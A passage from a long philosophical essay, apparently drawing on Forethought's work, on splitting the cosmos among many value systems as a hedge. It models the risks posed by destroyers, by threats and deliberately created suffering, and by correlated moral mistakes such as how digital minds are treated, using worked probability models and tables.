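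Cirkovic also cites the "asteroid test", under which a risk caused by humans is acceptable if it is smaller than the largest unavoidable natural risk, traditionally estimated at about 10^−8 per year. This may be a sensible standard for one laboratory, but if a million independent owners each ran an experiment that barely passed, the combined risk would be about 1% per year.

JordanStone lists other dangers, including self-replicating machines that hunt down civilisations. Finnveden thought an advanced civilisation could detect and destroy such machines before they became too strong. JordanStone's follow-up post, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, puts the probability that galaxy-destroying risks are real at 20% to 70%, "depending on the day". Forethought considers it possible but rather unlikely that a single actor could destroy a great deal of value.

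### Adding destroyers to the auction

Forethought adds destroyers to its auction model as a fourth type of powerholder, alongside bodhisattvas, rivals and easygoers. The future is worth nothing if even one destroyer is present. Otherwise, its value is the bodhisattvas' share of the distant galaxies, as before.

The expected value now depends on the probability that there is no destroyer and at least one buyer. The probability of no destroyer is (1 − d)^N, and the probability of neither a destroyer nor a buyer is (1 − d − p − q)^N. Subtracting one from the other and multiplying by the bodhisattvas' average share gives

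p/(p + q) × [(1 − d)^N − (1 − d − p − q)^N].

The table uses the earlier rates of 1 in 10,000 for both bodhisattvas and rivals, and a destroyer rate of 1 in a million.

| Powerholders | Chance of at least one destroyer | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 26,500 | 2.6% | 0.50 | 0.48 |
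| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.50 | 0.18 |

For small rates, the expected value peaks near N = ln((d + p + q)/d)/(p + q), which is about 26,500 here. A group of that size has only a 0.5% chance of still lacking a buyer, so the next person has about a one-in-a-million chance of being the first buyer (0.005 × 0.0002). This equals her chance of being a destroyer, so adding more people does more harm than good on average.

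A risk-averse evaluator always prefers more powerholders when none of them are destroyers, because adding powerholders narrows the spread of outcomes. If some may be destroyers, even someone who cares only about avoiding a worthless future would stop at about 46,000 powerholders, where the chance of a worthless future is still 5.5%.

How rare destroyers are has little effect on the best number of powerholders, but a large effect on how much is lost by exceeding that number.

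| Destroyer rate | Best number of powerholders | Expected value at the best number | Expected value with a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,500 | 0.19 | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 15,200 | 0.41 | Almost 0 |
| 1 in a million | 26,500 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 1 in 10 million | 38,000 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 in 100 million | 49,500 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Forethought makes what it calls a wild guess that the rate d is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million, with every order of magnitude equally likely, and finds that more powerholders help up to about 10,000. Averaged over that range, with p and q still at 1 in 10,000, the formula gives an expected value that peaks at 0.42 with about 18,000 powerholders, then falls to 0.34 with 100,000 and 0.22 with a million.

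If p and q are equal and vary over the wide range used for the auction, from 1 in a million to 1 in 4, the expected value peaks at about 17,000 powerholders. The expected value is then 0.22 for a million powerholders, only a little higher than the 0.18 for a hundred.

These figures assume that a destroyer would succeed. Suppose instead there is only a 10% chance that physics and technology allow one actor to destroy everything. With d at one in a million, the expected value with a million powerholders is then 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.18, or about 0.47. All powerholders live under the same laws of physics, so adding more of them can't raise the chance of disaster above 10%. This also weakens JordanStone's argument that tiny chances accumulate to near certainty. They do if each civilisation really has some chance of causing the disaster, but the chance that anyone could cause it doesn't grow with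 the number of civilisations.

### When diversification makes large losses likelier

In finance, diversifying can sometimes increase risk. Kousky and Cooke write in *The Unholy Trinity* that managers can rely on traditional diversification if losses are independent and never terribly severe. Ibragimov (2009), in *Portfolio diversification and value at risk under thick-tailedness*, shows that the usual preference for diversification reverses when losses are extremely heavy-tailed, meaning that larger losses are only slightly less likely than smaller ones. He measures risk by value at risk, the loss that a portfolio has only a small chance, such as 1%, of exceeding.

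Suppose an investor splits her money equally between two independent assets instead of holding one. Each asset must now do twice as badly to cost her the same amount, but either one can do so. If the probability of losing more than x falls in proportion to 1/x², a loss twice as large is a quarter as likely, so splitting halves her chance of a very large loss. If it falls in proportion to 1/√x, a loss twice as large is about 71% as likely, so splitting raises her chance by about 41%. Splitting increases the risk in this way whenever the probability falls more slowly than 1/x, in which case the average loss is infinite. Ibragimov finds that diversification still works for moderately heavy tails.

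A destroyer resembles the extreme case, but the theorem does not strictly apply. Halving a holding in a heavy-tailed asset halves the loss, whereas shrinking a destroyer's share does not reduce the loss he can cause, so each added actor brings a new chance of disaster and no protection. The loss is also capped at the whole future, so its average is finite. Ibragimov and Walden, in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large*, obtain similar results for capped losses if the range of possible losses is wide enough. The destroyer model needs only a single fixed size of loss, as long as it falls on everybody.

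Insurers can sometimes handle catastrophic risk by pooling more of it. *Nondiversification Traps in Catastrophe Insurance Markets* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2009) explains why insurers may refuse to cover catastrophes even when the whole market is large enough to share the risk fully. Pooling more risk doesn't solve the problem of an actor who can destroy everyone's share, because nobody outside the pool is left to absorb the loss.

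### Lasting conflict between settled regions

War could also ruin a division of the cosmos, even if nobody wanted to destroy everything. Torres (2018), in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, concluded that settling space could make human annihilation more likely. Torres set out the reasoning in the journal *Futures* the same year, using the theory of the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes held that people without a government fall into a war of all against all, because they compete for scarce things, fear one another and want a reputation that deters attackers. In Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a blog post about the article, the argument runs roughly as follows:

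1. Keeping the peace in space requires some institution that can maintain order between settlements.
2. No such institution is possible. Settlers would evolve into different species that understand the world differently, vast distances would prevent them from sharing rules, and enormously destructive weapons would make deterrence unreliable.
3. So if humanity settles space, it cannot rule out a catastrophic war.

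Countries on Earth often keep the peace without a world government, perhaps because democracies and trading partners rarely fight each other. Torres replied that space colonies might be neither democracies nor trading partners, and recommended delaying settlement as long as possible. Daniel Deudney's *Dark Skies* (2020) also argues that expanding into space increases existential risk. JordanStone recalls that Deudney treated a self-sustaining Mars colony as the point of no return, because Earth could no longer control it. Kovic (2021), in *Risks of space colonization*, considers colonisation humanity's best chance of long-term survival, but warns that some of its risks could do far more harm than all the good humanity might achieve.

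The argument as Philosophical Disquisitions presents it shows only that war is possible, and its author thinks isolation would make war less likely. Colonies that don't compete for resources have little reason to care what their neighbours 200 light-years away are doing, and people crowded together on Earth may be in more danger.

Like Forethought, Cirkovic expects star systems to favour the defender, and points out that billions of undefended stars would be easier targets. Finnveden also leaned towards defence, because destroying something very far away means concentrating energy on a tiny area, and the target can dodge by moving unpredictably. JordanStone at first argued that attackers have the advantage, because destroying has always been easier than building. For example, nuclear weapons could destroy within an hour a country that took thousands of years to create. In *Introduction to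 the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, however, JordanStone leans towards defence on the basis of fundamental physics, while finding it hard to say how large the advantage is.

A defensive advantage would help a division of resources last, but it wouldn't protect against vacuum decay, because no known defence would stop the expanding bubble. Isolation doesn't help much either, since distant neighbours who don't care what others are doing won't notice one of them preparing a disaster.

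Cirkovic also expects peace because he thinks aggression comes from natural selection and that future beings will escape its influence. This may be true of most of them, but in the destroyer model one exception among thousands or millions is enough to destroy everyone's share. He concedes that a virulent political or religious movement might still arise.

His moral objection matters more for the portfolio argument. If diversity inescapably leads to war, he says, then diversity on Earth is also dangerous, and more so because opponents there are within easy reach. He argues that the worst atrocities in history came from attempts to impose uniformity. Allowing only one value system to avoid destroyers would give up the hedge and require trusting whoever chose that system.

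### Commitments before anyone leaves

Forethought doubts that a destroyer would succeed, mainly because the other powerholders would see the danger coming. The destroyer's best chance is to wait until people have spread across space and then act in secret. The others could therefore refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without verifiably committing not to attempt such destruction. Finnveden and another commenter on JordanStone's post suggested sending AI monitors with the settlers to enforce these commitments.

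In the auction model, if commitments stopped 99% of would-be destroyers, a rate of one in a million would fall to one in 100 million, and the expected value with a million powerholders would rise from 0.18 to 0.50. Stopping 90% would raise it to 0.45. Honest powerholders would give up little by agreeing, so a refusal would be a warning sign.

The main weakness is timing, because a single early mission could start an expansion that spreads by itself. JordanStone worries that people may launch ships before they have the wisdom to set good terms. Finnveden expects interstellar travel to be so slow and difficult that very capable AI would come first and, if people had learned to align it with their goals, would have plenty of time to find solutions. JordanStone grants that faster ships could probably overtake the first slow ones.

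Commitments also have to cover dangers that nobody has thought of. JordanStone guesses that the post lists fewer than half of the risks that could destroy a galactic civilisation. Monitors can look for equipment that might trigger vacuum decay, but they might not recognise a method that physicists haven't yet discovered. Monitoring would also have to continue for billions of years, while the settlers and their descendants changed.

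Ord suggested making sure that almost no settlement could cause such a disaster. Some could consist only of machines that produce happiness or collect energy. Others could be low-tech utopias, or virtual worlds whose inhabitants have no way to affect anything outside. A value system could then have a large share without anyone there being able to destroy the rest. This would suit people who want as much happiness as possible, but those who value scientific discovery or control over their own surroundings would lose a great deal.

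*Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* considers limiting how much each actor can own, in case destruction takes enormous amounts of energy. If it took the energy of a million stars, keeping every owner below that threshold would mean dividing 10^22 star systems among more than 10^16 owners and preventing them from pooling their stars. Someone would have to enforce the limit, and it would not prevent destruction by a method that needed little energy.

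The danger would also shrink if advanced civilisations agreed not to risk destroying everything. JordanStone calls this possibility one of the strongest reasons for less alarm. It helps a portfolio because the value systems would only need to agree on this and could still disagree about almost everything else. The hardest people to persuade would be those who think an empty universe is better than one containing terrible suffering. JordanStone thinks the most likely motive for destroying a galaxy is the wish to end suffering on an astronomical scale, and so wants any system that guards against destroyers to prevent such suffering too.

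## A share used to create suffering or to threaten others

If the cosmos is divided among many value systems, the adherents of one might fill their own galaxies with suffering, or threaten to do so unless others meet their demands. Unlike people who destroy what others own, they would use only their own resources, but the suffering would still make the future as a whole worse.

Forethought expects some future people to try to maximise the good, and a much smaller but nonzero number to try to maximise the bad. Most suffering would probably have more ordinary causes. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) describes several. Settlers could spread wild animals, most of which die painfully soon after birth, to other planets. Scientists could simulate evolution in such detail that the simulated creatures feel pain. Programs that do useful work might also suffer, and their owners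 might run vast numbers of them for profit.

### Why a small share can outweigh the rest

Suppose one group uses a fraction t of all resources to create bads, things that make the world worse, such as lives of suffering. Everyone else uses their resources as well as possible. If bads weigh k times as much as the goods the same resources could have produced, the future's score is (1 − t) − kt, where 1 is the best possible future and 0 is an empty one.

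If bads and goods weigh the same, a group that fills 1% of the cosmos with bads lowers the score from 1 to 0.98. If bads weigh 100 times as much, the score is −0.01, slightly worse than no future at all. MacAskill uses these figures to show how much harm a small fraction of resources can do. If bads weigh k times as much as goods, the score reaches zero when the share filled with bads is 1/(1 + k). At a weight of 1,000, a tenth of 1% of resources is enough to cancel the value of the rest.

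The value of k might be large because some moral views give more weight to suffering than to happiness, and because bads may take fewer resources to produce than goods. It is much easier to cause a human being terrible pain than great joy. Forethought suggests that this is because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes, by dying, but cannot improve them by as much in that time. Minds that evolution did not shape might feel joy as intense as the worst pain. If people learned to create such minds, k might fall towards 1.

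Value might also have an upper limit but no lower one. Suppose g units of goods are worth g/(g + 1), which never reaches 1, while each unit of bads subtracts 1. Total value then depends on whether the upper limit is applied before subtracting the bads (separate counting) or afterwards (joint counting).

| Future | Counted separately | Counted jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 goods, no bads | 0.83 | 0.83 |
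| 10 goods, 1 bad | −0.09 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 goods, 10 bads | −9.0 | 0.999 |

Forethought considers separate counting more natural. Under this approach, extra goods soon stop mattering, and the score depends almost entirely on the amount of suffering.

Bads produced by other groups complicate the portfolio argument, because views with a low ceiling on goods otherwise need the fewest resources to hedge. Forethought argues that even if a single galaxy can nearly satisfy such a view, a future in which a decent group has a share is close to the best possible only if the other groups don't produce bads. If they do, the future could be anything from somewhat good to almost as bad as possible, depending on how many resources they use.

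Suppose there is a limit to how much bad things can count against a future, just as there is for good things. This doesn't help much, since one star system's worth of suffering among 10^22 can still prevent a mostly great future. MacAskill puts global wealth at $400 trillion, so the equivalent today would be the world spending about four millionths of a cent on bad things. With such a limit, most of the damage comes from the first few star systems used for bad things, so cutting a cruel group's share from 1% of the cosmos to a millionth hardly reduces it. Without a limit, the harm shrinks in proportion to the share.

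### Common-sense Infernotopia

Forethought argues that there is no limit to how bad a future can be. It describes a future called Common-sense Infernotopia, in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. A decision-maker can let this future happen or create a powerful technology that has probability p of painlessly ending civilisation before the suffering begins. Otherwise, the technology makes the hell ten times as large.

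If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, the technology is worth creating only when the chance of the larger hell is below 10%, so p must exceed 0.9. (Forethought gives the condition as p below 0.1, which is correct for the chance of the larger hell.) If the larger hell were only twice as bad, a p above 0.5 would be enough. Forethought finds the stricter condition at least fairly plausible. Growing tenfold seems to make a hell many times worse, though it doesn't seem to make a wonderful society anything like ten times better. However bad a hell is, it seems one could always make it twice as bad by making it much bigger.

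A floor on how low a world can score also leads to strange choices when the world is already near it. Someone who counts goods and bads separately would accept any amount of extra suffering for a small amount of goods, because the suffering barely lowers the score. Someone who counts them jointly would accept a coin toss between a vast amount of extra suffering and just enough goods to balance the existing bads.

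If badness has no floor but goodness has a low ceiling, very small probabilities of disaster become decisive:

1. A common-sense utopia around one star is close to the ceiling, so give it a value of 1.
2. A hell around one star is at least as bad as that utopia is good, so its value is −1 or lower.
3. There are about 10^22 accessible star systems, so a hell that used them all would have a value of −10^22 or lower.
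4. If the chance of that hell is ε and every other future reaches the ceiling, the expected value of human survival is about 1 − ε × 10^22.
5. Survival therefore has negative expected value if ε is greater than one in 10^22, and it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that it is smaller.

Forethought presents this as a difficulty for bounded views. On this version of the view, promoting human extinction might be one of the best things to do. Maxipok recommends the opposite, and bounded views had seemed to support it because any civilisation that survived would come close to the ceiling. Forethought also finds it strange that the most plausible of the easily satisfied bounded views should be unusually likely to favour extinction. The conclusion might not follow if, after human extinction, aliens would settle our part of the universe and be more likely than humans to create a hell there.

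A reader who thinks that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness could accept the argument instead. She would conclude that the chance of a hell matters more than almost anything else about how people divide the cosmos, and that anyone who might create one should have no share. Tomasik, who holds such values, estimates a roughly 70% chance that human settlement of space would cause more suffering than it prevents. His estimate does not count happiness.

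He would still accept settlement in return for safeguards, because he expects someone to keep developing the technology and those who do to eventually hold most of the world's power. Opponents would have only a tiny chance of stopping them, but a better chance of preventing much of the suffering through a deal. They would also benefit from a deal in the 30% of cases where settlement turned out to reduce suffering anyway.

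The 1-in-10^22 calculation gives enormous weight to a minute probability, which is the kind of fanaticism that bounded views are often meant to avoid. A view with a ceiling on value but no floor prevents tiny chances of vast goods from controlling a decision, but not tiny chances of vast bads. Someone who rejects fanaticism in general therefore has a reason to distrust the calculation, whatever she would otherwise conclude from it.

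### Threats

An executed threat is a harm that someone threatened and then carried out because another person refused their demand. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she would use for things he doesn't value. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. A trade, by contrast, leaves neither side thinking the world is worse because of the other.

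Threats can damage a division of resources even if nobody carries them out. Forethought suggests that people who hold the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others and could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. If value is linear and they surrender half of a 10% share, the future loses half its value, although nobody has suffered. Groups that care about what happens in other people's galaxies are the easiest to threaten.

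There is little public writing on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely. Forethought says it hasn't studied threats closely, but its essay considers whether moral trade could still produce a mostly great future under each of the main types of moral view. The table shows Forethought's judgements, with the middle column assuming that people spend a small but meaningful fraction of resources on carrying out threats.

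| If the correct view has... | With some executed threats | If people can prevent such threats |
|---|---|---|
| A ceiling, goods and bads counted jointly, bads not much weightier | Mostly great future likely | Likely |
| A ceiling, goods and bads counted jointly, bads much weightier | Unlikely | Likely |
| A ceiling and a floor at least as far from zero, counted separately | Unlikely, with a net value of zero at most | Likely |
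| A ceiling and no floor, or a much deeper one, counted separately | Unlikely, and probably worse than nothing | Likely |
| No ceiling, bads not much weightier | Uncertain, and unlikely unless the view is unusually resource-compatible with others | Much the same |
| No ceiling, bads much weightier | Unlikely | Also unlikely, because rival linear views gain little from trade |

Only the view in the first row is robust to threats, and it is the same narrow kind of view that can make do with a single galaxy. The last column may be too optimistic because it leaves out people who create suffering for reasons other than threats.

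Forethought concludes that people should try hard to prevent value-destroying threats, even if this requires considerable sacrifice, and should give small shares to easily satisfied views, because those views need so few resources. These two aims can conflict, because each additional shareholder might make threats or create suffering.

### Whether to include a doubtful view

As an invented example of how an observer might weigh that risk, suppose she is considering giving 1% of all resources to a view she thinks has a 5% chance of being right. She also thinks there is a 2% chance that its adherents will use the whole share to create extreme bads, which count k times as much as goods made from the same resources.

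If the view is easily satisfied, 1% of resources might secure 90% of what it values. Including it then adds 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 to her expected score. The expected harm is 0.02 × 0.01 × k, or 0.0002k, so including the view raises her expected score if k is below 225. If value is linear in resources on this view, the 1% share secures only 1% of the possible value. The expected benefit falls to 0.0005, and including the view raises her expected score only if k is below 2.5.

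In general, including a view is worthwhile when k is below pv/(hs), where p is the chance that the view is right, v is the fraction of its possible value that the share secures, h is the chance of harm and s is the size of the share. The table shows how much this limit changes when one input changes. It also includes a view on which the fraction of value secured is the square root of the share, so a 1% share secures 10% of the possible value.

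| Change | Easily satisfied view | Square-root value | Linear value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 225 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 10% chance of being right | 450 | 50 | 5 |
| 1% chance of being right | 45 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2% chance of harm | 2,250 | 250 | 25 |
| 10% chance of harm | 45 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Share of 0.1%, which still secures 90% on the first view | 2,250 | 79 | 2.5 |

For a linear view, the size of the share does not change the limit on k, because a smaller share reduces the benefit and the harm in the same proportion. For an easily satisfied view, the best share is the smallest that is enough. If one galaxy out of 20 billion secures 99% of what the view values, including it is worthwhile until k reaches about 50 billion.

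These figures ignore the value that the 1% would have produced elsewhere. If the rest of the division has an expected score of about 0.5 and value is linear in resources, giving up 1% lowers the expected score by about 0.005. For the easily satisfied view, this reduces the limit on k from 225 to 200. For the linear view, this loss is ten times the benefit, so including that view lowers the expected score even if its adherents never harm anyone. An observer who includes it anyway must be risk-averse or think that the 1% would have achieved very little elsewhere.

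She is also unlikely to know k, and the expected harm depends on its average. If she is 99% sure that k is 1 but gives a 1% chance to 100,000, the average is about 1,000, which is too high for every view in the first row of the table. If she accepts the ceiling and the lack of a floor in the Infernotopia argument, k is about 10^22. The easily satisfied view should then get its 1% only if the chance of harm is below about one in 2 × 10^21.

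The average value an observer assigns to a future also depends on how she compares scores across moral views. MacAskill describes an observer with equal credence in three kinds of utilitarianism. The first sets no limits on value, the second has a ceiling and a matching floor, and the third has a ceiling but no floor, so on that view the worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good. If she gives extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1 on every view, the worst feasible future has an average value of −3,334.

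Another method compares the views in pairs. Suffering seems to be equally bad on both views without a floor, and a utopia seems to be equally good on both views with a ceiling. If so, the stakes are highest on the view without limits, and on average the worst future is only about twice as bad as the best future is good.

MacAskill applies both methods to a choice between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option has a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The risky one has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. With his illustrative numbers, and dystopia as the worst feasible future, the safe option scores 0.53 by the first method and the risky one about −333. The risky option is better by the pairwise method, scoring 0.17 against 0.02 for the safe one.

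Including a doubtful view resembles taking a risky option, so a decision-maker's method for weighing views may determine whether she includes it, whatever she thinks of its adherents. MacAskill doubts one method because it ties the weight of each view to the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using this method would then have had to cut the weight of the view that value has no upper limit by a factor of more than a billion, which he finds absurd. He regards such comparisons as very difficult and draws no strong conclusion from them.

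### Wrongful exclusion and wrongful inclusion

The observer can err by excluding a correct view or by including one whose adherents do grave harm. If the correct view is easily satisfied, excluding it loses up to 90% of the future's possible value to save 1% of the resources, whereas if it is linear, excluding it loses only the 1% of value its share would have secured.

The risks of wrongly excluding and wrongly including views both grow with the number of views. If a decision-maker excludes ten rival views with a 5% chance each of being right, there is a 50% chance that the right view has no share. If she includes all ten, and each independently has a 2% chance of doing grave harm, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them will. On these figures, wrongful exclusion is more likely, but the loss from it can't exceed the value of the best possible future. The harm from wrongful inclusion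 has no limit if there is no limit to how bad a future can be. Someone who thinks bad things count a few times as much as good things should therefore worry more about excluding easily satisfied views, while someone who thinks they may count thousands of times as much should worry more about including them.

Both errors may also be hard to notice and correct. Forethought observes that societies made progress against discrimination and cruelty partly because the victims protested and organised. Chickens can't protest, and future designers could create digital minds that never complain. If the observer excludes the only view that cares about such beings, they may never have an advocate. But beings who suffer inside an included group's share may be just as unable to object. On views that count goods and bads separately, later goods can't make up for their suffering.

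The observer's estimate of the harm also depends on her own moral judgement, which may be mistaken. Tomasik mentions people who consider it a moral duty to seed life throughout the galaxy, which he thinks would multiply the suffering of wild animals. If she excludes them as cruel and they are right about the value of nature, she has made the kind of error that dividing resources was supposed to guard against. She therefore has a reason to be slower to exclude people who accept suffering as part of something they value than people who want suffering for its own sake, an aim that hardly any serious moral view recommends.

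### Bans and contracts

The observer can reduce both risks by giving the view a share only if its adherents refrain from certain acts. Tomasik gives the example of a company that trains robots with a very effective algorithm that makes them suffer. Campaigners want the algorithm banned by law. The two sides agree that the company may use it only when it shows an ethics committee a clear need. The robots suffer much less, and the company keeps the uses that matter most to it.

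In the inclusion example, suppose a ban cuts the chance of harm from 2% to 0.2% but also prevents some of what the easily satisfied view values, so that its share secures 80% instead of 90%. The expected benefit falls from 0.045 to 0.04, and the limit on k rises from 225 to 2,000. The observer should prefer the share with the ban if k is above about 28. A ban on extreme suffering would take little from most value systems, because few of them require such suffering. People who want wild ecosystems exactly as they are would lose much more.

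The ban also needs enforcement in distant places. Tomasik suggests that each galaxy could contain a balanced mixture of groups, so that the groups could keep one another in check. Nobody would then need to send inspectors across millions of light-years, but one group might eliminate the others in its galaxy before anyone elsewhere could intervene.

Enforceable contracts could help groups trade safely, but they could also make threats more credible. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that groups might bind themselves, or even alter their own minds, to produce things others regard as bad unless they receive more resources. A system for enforcing voluntary agreements would therefore need to refuse some of them.

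This is why a ban on threats would be valuable, but Forethought doubts that all the groups would agree to one or that it would last. In the essay's notes, Forethought also infers from the limits of existing law that it may be very difficult to draw an objective line that excludes all value-destroying threats. Most legal systems forbid threats to commit crimes and don't uphold contracts signed under duress. But a person may lawfully ask someone for money by saying "I will be sad otherwise", even if this distresses the person asked.

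Ord's problem of counterfactual trust also makes it hard to tell threats from trades. A group that asks for payment to stop filling its galaxies with wild animals is offering a moral trade if it would have created them anyway, but it is committing extortion if it created them only to get paid. Banning both kinds of payment would prevent useful bargains, while allowing both would let groups extort others by claiming to value whatever their victims most wanted to prevent. Groups that expected to gain from such claims would also have a reason to reject any clear rule.

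## Many societies that make the same moral mistake

A division of the cosmos can fail even if nobody means any harm. Suppose humanity shares the cosmos equally among 100 societies with different religions, politics and art. All of them depend on digital minds (minds that run on computers), which remain largely hypothetical according to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026). All of them also inherited from twenty-first-century Earth the assumption that nobody can wrong software, so each treats its digital minds as property. If the assumption is false, all 100 societies are wronging their digital minds. This is a correlated failure, in which several value systems go wrong together because of a common cause or a shared blind spot.

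Forethought thinks that if people create vast numbers of digital beings, these will probably far outnumber biological ones, so a mistake about how to treat them could lose most of the future's value. The mistake could be grave even if digital beings didn't suffer, because they might live much worse lives than they could have had. Switching one off might kill it, and owning one might be wrong even if it enjoyed its work. Forethought also describes the opposite mistake of giving digital beings full voting rights. They could soon become a large majority and take control, and if human values have a special importance, almost everything worthwhile might be lost.

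### How correlation weakens the hedge

Correlation measures how closely the societies' successes and failures go together. It is 0 if one society's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely, and 1 if they always err together. Suppose there are n equal shares, the value each society achieves has variance s², and every pair of societies has correlation r. To find the variance of the average, add the n variances to the n(n − 1) covariances between societies, each equal to rs², and divide by n²:

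[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

Adding societies shrinks only the second term, (1 − r)/n. The table shows how much of a single society's variance remains.

| Correlation | 10 societies | 100 societies | A million societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 10.9% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a correlation of 0.5, 100 societies hedge slightly worse than two independent ones.

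In the digital minds case, suppose each society has a 50% chance of getting the question wrong. With probability r, all of them inherit a single answer, and otherwise each reaches its own independently. The correlation between any two societies' answers is then r. If r is 0, the chance that all 100 are wrong is about one in 10^30. If r is 0.5, the chance is 25%, and it would still be 25% with a million societies.

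Correlation between the societies' errors doesn't change the average outcome, since half the societies are right on average whatever the correlation r is. A risk-neutral observer has no reason to mind correlation if value is proportional to the fraction of societies that are right. If value is instead the square root of that fraction, the expected value falls from about 0.71 when the societies err independently to 0.60 when r is 0.5 and 0.50 when they always err together.

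The earlier example, in which exactly one of n views was right, is the opposite extreme. Equal shares guaranteed 1/n of the possible value there because one view had to be right, and they are a perfect hedge only under that condition. The correlation in that case is −1/(n − 1), which makes the variance in the formula zero.

### Why every society may be wrong about something large

Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that even a well-meaning society is probably doing something terrible without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many people share responsibility, comparable to victimising about a million people a year.

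Williams's first argument is inductive. Nearly every other society has had horrific moral blind spots. The Romans considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they kept slaves and crucified people. Hundreds of generations have believed their values were right, and he thinks it would be naive to assume that ours is the first to be correct. If any generation does get everything right, its parents probably got nearly everything right, and our parents did not.

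His second argument is that a society can go wrong in many ways. Suppose someone is 95% confident on each of 15 independent issues, such as abortion, imprisonment and world poverty, that her society's practice isn't catastrophic. Her confidence that none of the 15 practices is catastrophic should then be 0.95^15, or about 46%. Williams considers this figure generous, partly because many possible mistakes exclude one another. For example, a society can't punish criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 mistakes excluded one another, her confidence should be only 25%. But if the same good judgement lay behind all her beliefs, so that they were right or wrong together, her confidence could be as high as 95%.

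Williams writes for people who believe in moral facts, but an anti-realist can make a similar argument by her own standards.

If every society is probably wrong about something large, dividing resources helps only where their mistakes differ. Suppose ten societies each face Williams's 15 issues, with a 5% chance of getting each one wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are making some catastrophic mistake is about 0.2%. If they all make the same mistakes, the chance is 54%. With 100 issues instead of 15, even ten independent societies have only a 6% chance of including one that is right about everything. But on any particular issue, about 95% of independent societies would still be right.

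The historical record in the inductive argument weakens the case for the hedge. Williams, who says he is no historian, doubts that any other society avoided all three of systematic discrimination, unnecessary wars and routine torture. Societies with very different religions and customs made the same mistakes, so such differences may not protect against shared moral error.

Williams sees three limits to hedging against particular mistakes:

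- Many issues have no safe side. Abortion may be as serious as murder. If sentience matters instead, slaughtering a hundred million pigs a year in the United States may be a catastrophe. If neither fetuses nor animals matter, the culture may have pressed women into life-changing burdens for nothing.
- Guarding against one mistake uses up resources needed to guard against another.
- Nobody can guard against a mistake that nobody has thought of. Williams imagines that every human brain contains a second, subordinate consciousness, which would mean 300 million slaves in America whom nobody has noticed.

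Dividing the cosmos among many societies can get around the first limit, because different societies can take different sides. It also eases the second, because each society can guard against different mistakes. But if nobody has asked a moral question, no society will have taken a side on it, and all of them could make the same mistake.

### When every part has to go right

According to Forethought, a rich and peaceful civilisation could make many other moral mistakes. It might create huge numbers of people with modest lives when fewer, happier people would be better, or the reverse. It might fill space with beings who feel bliss but have no autonomy or friendships, or devote everything to rich lives of striving when only pleasure matters. It might preserve the values of the early twenty-first century and miss later progress, or let its values drift until they are worthless. Even the fear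 of moral error could do great harm by making a society overbearing and paranoid.

In the toy model described earlier, the future's value is the product of five independent factors, each between 0 and 1, and averages about 0.03. If the cosmos is divided among 100 societies that each draw their own five factors, the average value across them is still about 0.03, but its standard deviation falls from 0.056 to 0.006, so a poor result becomes nearly certain.

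Now suppose all 100 societies share one factor, their treatment of digital minds, and differ on the other four. The correlation between the amounts of value any two societies achieve is only about 0.10, so the hedge still removes about 89% of the variance. But if the shared factor is 0.1, no society can achieve more than a tenth of the possible value, however well it does on the other four.

The model probably exaggerates how bad the average future is, because a society wise enough to do well on one factor may do well on the others too. If a single quality determined all five, the average would be 1/6. This kind of correlation within a society raises the average, but correlation between societies makes dividing resources among them a weaker hedge.

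### What makes societies err together

Every society in a division would descend from one species on one planet, and most would inherit much of the same recent history. Human societies' values may already be converging. Forethought cites the World Values Survey, which finds that as societies industrialise, their values tend to become more secular and place more emphasis on self-expression. This could be progress towards the truth, but Forethought suggests it could also be a historical accident, a result of industrial economies rewarding liberal values, or a product of the pressure to get along with trading partners. On each of the last three explanations, many societies moved in the same direction for a reason unrelated to moral truth. Societies that depended on digital labour would likewise all have an incentive to believe that their workers didn't matter.

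Pressure to conform can change beliefs as well as behaviour. The Mormon Church once defended polygamy as a religious practice, and the US federal government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation that prohibited plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Conformity can spread good values too, as when pressure from Britain led many countries to abolish the slave trade. In either case, conformity makes societies' judgements more alike, so the number of societies is a poorer guide to how many independent attempts there have been to find the right answer.

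A small group could also seize power and divide the cosmos among its members. Forethought thinks such a group would probably be close-knit, such as the employees of one AI company or the officials of one administration. Owners of capital would vary more. The members of a close-knit group might each take a separate galaxy and still share most of their assumptions. Sharing power with a second uniform group from a different background would at least add a second set of assumptions to the hedge.

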